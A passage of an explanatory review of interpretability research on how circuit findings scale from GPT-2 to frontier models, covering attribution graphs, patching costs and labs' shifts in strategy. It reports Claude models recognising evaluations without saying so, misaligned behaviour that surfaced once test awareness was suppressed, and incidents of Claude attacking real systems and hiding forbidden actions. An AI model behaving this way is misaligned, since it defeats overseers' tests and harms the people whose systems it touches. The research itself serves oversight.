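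The models may also have more in common on IOI than the table suggests. Removing the inhibition heads in OLMoE did not change which answer came first, but it cut the right name's average logit lead over the wrong one from 3.95 to 0.95, so inhibition heads mattered in all three models. Pythia's dependence on previous-token heads is compatible with the algorithm found in GPT-2 small, where these heads pass information to the induction heads. The other two models are harder to reconcile with that algorithm, since they did better without previous-token heads.

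The result for Pythia's mover heads conflicts with Tigges and colleagues, who counted such heads among the main contributors to IOI in that family. Redundancy may explain part of the conflict, since Pythia began to prefer the wrong name when Xu removed the mover and inhibition heads together. The selection methods also differed. Tigges and colleagues first looked for heads that affected the task, while Xu chose them by their attention patterns. Comparing these results with the original circuit also calls for caution, because GPT-2 small preferred the right name on only 57% of Xu's prompts, against 99.3% in the original study.

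Xu's random controls are also relevant to Venkatesh's comparison of Pythia and Qwen2.5. The larger Qwen models depended on the first layer for recalling facts as well as for IOI. Removing all the attention heads in that layer cut accuracy on facts by 36% in the 0.5-billion-parameter model, 97% in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 93% in the 7-billion-parameter model. Venkatesh interprets this as an abrupt reorganisation of the circuit above a certain size.

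However, Xu found that removing five random first-layer heads from OLMo lowered its accuracy at continuing sequences, such as days of the week, by 57.5 points on average. Venkatesh did not compare the decisive heads with random ones from the same layer.

The pattern was the opposite in Pythia. To do 80% of the possible damage to induction, Venkatesh had to remove 22 heads in the 1.4-billion-parameter model and 28 in the 6.9-billion one. For a set of facts that all the Pythia models got right, he had to remove 50 and 93. For IOI, removing two or three heads had been enough in the same models, so how widely a behaviour is spread depends heavily on the task as well as the model.

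### How far the tests reach

These comparisons used models far smaller than frontier models. The largest had 2.8 billion parameters in Tigges and colleagues' circuit analysis, 4 billion in Li and Subramani's study, 7 billion in Venkatesh's, and 8 billion in the study by Shao and colleagues, who note that most direct searches for circuits stop at around that size.

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) examines how Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3-70B and Llama-3.1-405B keep track of what characters in a story believe. It proposes that the models link each character to an object and its state, then look back to these links when a question names the character and object. The study used these three models because they performed well on the task, so it does not show whether a small model would use the same mechanism.

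Llama-3.1-405B has about 50 times as many parameters as the largest model in the other comparisons, but it came out in July 2024 and is more than two years behind the frontier. Developers of frontier models rarely publish parameter counts, so the remaining difference in size is unknown. None of these studies follows a single circuit from a model the size of GPT-2 to one with hundreds of billions of parameters.

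## Circuits in a production model, and the dispute over cost

Chinchilla was a research model that the public never used. In March 2025, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published circuits from a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They call it a frontier model, though it was Anthropic's "lightweight" model even then, and it is now two years old, having come out in October 2024. Anthropic has not published its size.

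### Tracing a single answer

Lieberum and colleagues had treated each of Chinchilla's MLP layers as one unit. To see inside MLP layers, Lindsey and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder, a substitute that imitates the MLPs' outputs using 30 million features in place of the neurons. Only a few features are active at once, and many respond to something a person can name, such as a particular word or a sentiment.

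The researchers then run Claude on one prompt and note which features are active. The substitute does not reproduce Claude exactly, so they add the difference back in as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. They also copy the attention patterns from the original run and hold them fixed. One feature's direct influence on a later feature is then its activation multiplied by a constant, which is easy to compute. The result is an attribution graph, with features as nodes and influences as links. The researchers delete whatever hardly affects the answer and group features with related meanings by hand. Finally, they test the graph by suppressing or activating groups of features in Claude itself.

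In the simplest example, Claude completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorised the answer or worked out the state first. In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to promote "Austin". A shortcut also operates alongside this path. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas group, Claude named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a prompt about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento". Claude therefore does use the state as an intermediate step, at least for this sentence.

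A less obvious result came from a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it", and Claude ended the second with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude began the second line. Changing them altered the final word only when the change was made at the line break. Lindsey and colleagues found such planning features in only about half the poems they examined. Either Claude does not always plan, or the substitute has no features for some of the planned words.

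The researchers estimate that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Understanding one graph took a person a few hours, even when the prompt had only tens of words. The published cases are successes, which the researchers call a biased sample, and even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. When the researchers alter a feature, they fix the activations up to a chosen layer, so the direct effects before that layer are bound to match the graph. This makes some of the tests weaker than they look. The researchers put the most trust in changes to Claude's answers.

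Attribution graphs differ from the GPT-2 work in two ways that matter for scale. Each graph covers one prompt, whereas the IOI circuit covers a whole class of sentences, so researchers have to check separately whether the same mechanism operates on other prompts. The method also takes attention patterns as given, so it cannot explain why a head attends where it does. In IOI, that would leave out what the inhibition heads do.

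### Why Claude got easy questions wrong

Later work by the same team fills part of the gap concerning attention. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (November 2025) described an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 two-option multiple-choice questions. When a statement before the question suggested that the user would use the answer to do harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%.

The researchers considered three explanations for the wrong answers and were left with interference. A signal associated with declining a request and offering something safer lowered the usual answer-selecting heads' attention to text that the model had represented as harmful, and this often left the wrong answer slightly ahead. The researchers rejected the explanation that the model had lost the information about which answer was right, because a feature that marks correct answers was still more active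 on the right option in about 93% of cases. They also rejected the explanation that the heads had selected the right answer and a later part of the network had switched it, because those heads, which they link to the ones in Chinchilla, were often attending to the wrong option.

The researchers tested this account by weakening the signal while the model ran, and accuracy returned to 93%. A second test, which altered how harmful the right answer appeared to the model, did not consistently restore accuracy. The researchers suspect that the model assesses harm across many layers, and they found that the unexplained remainder of the activations also plays some role. They ask readers to treat the work like preliminary results a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

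With two options, 48.1% is about chance, which fits a mechanism that interferes with the choice better than one that reliably picks the wrong answer. The study is also the closest thing to a direct continuation of the Chinchilla work. Researchers found heads with a similar role in a commercial model and could use them to explain a behaviour that matters for safety. Before its training as an assistant, the model answered every question correctly even with the harmful statement, so the behaviour appeared during that training, but the researchers do not know how.

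It is unclear whether anyone has published a comparable circuit for a frontier model of 2026. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) studies Claude Opus 4.6 by training one copy of the model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. During an audit before the model's release, these descriptions revealed cases in which Claude believed that it was being tested and did not say so. The descriptions are not circuits, because they indicate what the model represents at one point without identifying the parts that produced it.

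### The cost in computation

GPT-2 small has 156 heads and MLPs, which form about 12,000 pairs. Chinchilla has 5,200, which form about 13.5 million pairs. Patching each head and MLP once takes 33 times as many runs in Chinchilla, and patching every pair takes more than 1,100 times as many. Each run also takes about 600 times as much computation, because computation per run is roughly proportional to the number of parameters.

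Lieberum and colleagues used 128 prompts. Testing each pair once on every prompt would take 1.7 billion runs. If a prompt has about 100 tokens, mapping one behaviour this way would take roughly 4% of the computation used to train Chinchilla.

Attribution patching avoids most of this expense by estimating the effect of a patch without performing it. Let L be the quantity of interest, such as the right answer's logit minus the wrong one's. For a part whose output is a on the original prompt and a* on the altered one:

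effect of the patch ≈ (a* − a) · ∂L/∂a

The gradient ∂L/∂a gives the change in L for a small change in each number of the part's output. One backward pass, the same calculation used in training, computes this gradient for every part. Two forward passes supply a and a*, so the total is three passes whether the model has 156 parts or 5,200. For a connection between two parts, the researcher multiplies the change in the sender's output by the gradient at the receiver's input. This replaces 13.5 million extra runs with 13.5 million small multiplications.

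The estimate assumes that L responds linearly, but attention often doesn't. If a head gives nearly all its attention to one token, a small change to its query makes almost no difference, so the gradient is close to zero. A full patch might move the attention elsewhere and change the answer completely. Positive and negative effects can also cancel, making an important component appear to have little effect. Attribution patching is therefore best used to shortlist components, which researchers then check with real patches. The computation it saves also has limits in practice, since the study of Pythia models across training left out the two largest despite using a gradient method.

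### The cost in labour

Gradient-based ranking can place L40 H62 near the top of a list without showing that the head finds the label of the right option. To learn that, somebody has to inspect where the head attends, guess its function, and design prompts that could disprove the guess. Lieberum and colleagues identified this human work as the bottleneck. Faster computation does little to reduce it and may even add to it, because a faster search produces more candidates to explain.

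At three hours per graph, tracing circuits for every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take one person about 15 working years. An analyst would need to trace only the few tokens that matter, but choosing them also takes skill.

AI agents now do some of this work. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire use agents to describe neurons, then test how well the descriptions predict when the neurons fire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) use either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to select neurons for study. Agents can also carry out whole investigations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that agents were better at identifying what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, on a benchmark for this task, when they had the verbal descriptions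 of activations.

This saves researchers much of the time they used to spend labelling parts and picking promising ones. A circuit also requires an account of how the parts work together, and that account has to hold up under attempts to disprove it. The IOI circuit had a good description of every head but still failed the worst-case search in the paper that introduced it.

### Two teams change course

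In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the company's interpretability team had turned away from complete reverse-engineering. The team now starts from a safety problem, chooses a measurable task that tracks progress on it, and tries the simplest method first. Neel Nanda co-wrote both *A Pragmatic Vision* and the Chinchilla study.

Part of the reason was disappointment with sparse autoencoders, which the team had spent much of 2024 on. Like Anthropic's transcoder, these re-express a model's activations as a large set of rarely active features. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said he had not learned much in the first half of that year, when the team was trying to reconstruct the activations more accurately. The remaining error showed no sign of going away, and nobody knew how much error was acceptable. The team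 also cited self-repair, which prevents researchers from getting clean information by intervening on a model. And it pointed out that important behaviour now unfolds over long chains of reasoning, with random sampling and calls to outside tools, where most existing techniques struggle.

Only the last of these objections is specific to frontier models. Self-repair appeared in GPT-2 small, and reconstruction error affects methods that replace part of the model, not direct patching of heads. The last objection is serious because every circuit described so far explains a short answer to a short prompt, while an agent's decision may depend on thousands of tokens it wrote earlier.

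Google DeepMind's favourite example of the alternative comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's standard tests, partly because it had become good at recognising tests. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in its activations that represents awareness of being tested, then subtracted that direction. Misaligned behaviour then appeared in about 8% of cases. The researchers did this without a detailed account of how the model recognised tests. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method.

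Anthropic's team has since moved the same way. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) wrote that the team had historically aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks, but over the past year had shifted towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so reading a model's written reasoning may catch fewer problems, and the team wants monitors that inspect activations directly. Another reason is the demand for investigations after incidents in which Claude attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

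These reasons concern urgency and do not imply that circuit tracing failed. Researchers have more cause to study a model's internals when it reasons without writing its steps down. But a team that needs an answer before the next release will usually prefer a monitor it can build now to a circuit that may take months to trace and may explain only one behaviour.

### The case for understanding small models fully

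*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a late-2025 essay by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team writing in a personal capacity, defends the older goal. Its main argument is that knowing why a safety method works makes it more likely to keep working when models change, or at least gives some warning before it fails. Someone who fixes broken software by switching settings until it works has no idea when it will break again, and the essay argues that the same is true of safety methods that work for unknown reasons.

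The essay's evidence comes from models that its author's team trained from scratch to have sparse circuits. The attention heads in the IOI circuit have 1,664 channels in total, 64 per head, excluding the MLPs. In the sparse models, about half a dozen channels and neurons explain behaviours that are roughly as complex. The sparse circuits also pass a somewhat harder test, in which the team replaced everything outside a circuit with averages over the whole training distribution. These averages preserve much less information that could help the model than Wang and colleagues' averages over similar sentences. A person can often fully understand one of the sparse circuits with a day's work.

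The author concedes in the essay that the method cannot scale to frontier models. The hope is that a fully interpretable model on the scale of GPT-1 would reveal recurring patterns, which would make a model on the scale of GPT-2 easier to interpret, and so on for larger models. Nobody has yet built that first model. Randomly chosen neurons in the sparse models are still much harder to interpret than those in the selected circuits, and every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests of understanding that the author can devise. A model built to be interpretable is also easier to explain than one built to be useful, though the author guesses that the techniques will extend to existing models.

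A commenter below the essay doubts that the goal is attainable. The commenter argues that answering even one question about a model with certainty requires knowing everything about the model, because hidden structure elsewhere in it could change the answer. The commenter had once hoped that careful but imperfect arguments would be good enough, but became less optimistic because of self-repair and negative heads. They still want such research to continue, partly because it is more likely to apply to very different future systems. Google DeepMind likewise calls ambitious reverse-engineering "one bet among several", so the disagreement is mostly about how many people should work on it.

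### Did the early models mislead the field?

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata, now at Goodfire, challenges an assumption that both camps had largely shared, that neurons mix unrelated concepts. Cammarata helped establish that idea, but he now thinks he and others misread the evidence, much of which came from early models with peculiar faults.

One was InceptionV1, an image-recognition network whose last layer seemed to contain almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata retrained it with modern architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. This held across a 300-fold range of sizes. Smaller versions had broader neurons, such as one for all cars, while larger versions had neurons for particular kinds of car. If superposition had made the original neurons hard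 to interpret, the smaller versions should have packed unrelated things into the same neuron.

The evidence for language models is more tentative. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, and estimates that in Qwen3-32B roughly 90% of these halves have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. He reports similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3, but warns that the figures depend on what one counts as a single job.

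If he is right, researchers could build circuits from a model's own neurons without training millions of substitute features, and the reconstruction error that troubled Google DeepMind would disappear. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) provides independent support. Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what makes them fire. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so circuits may have readable parts but still be large.

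The sceptics' best evidence comes from *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), which measured how many neurons 23 open models needed on each token if their loss was allowed to rise by 2.9%. That is the small increase Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire had found when they kept only the most active 7.8% of neurons in the selected experts of one mixture-of-experts model. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the other three families of models without experts, though in one of them only by a factor of 1.4.

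A person who spent one minute on each of 286,000 neurons would need more than two working years to examine those for a single token. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Goodfire, since these neurons preserve the model's predictions on text in general, and one behaviour may need far fewer. But Li and Subramani found that the neurons that matter mostly change from one example of a task to the next. Legible neurons would make each step of an analysis easier, but there would still be a great many steps, and AI agents would have to do most of them.

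Other critics object to how much people have read into the essay. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch, and Nanda finds it interesting but doesn't think it changes the overall picture much. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. That figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because one can know what a neuron responds to without knowing how the model uses it.

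The largest models in inneratom-ai's test had 35 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 is an open model. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) expects at least some of Goodfire's work to carry over to the leading laboratories' own models, but notes that outsiders cannot check this because the architectures are secret.
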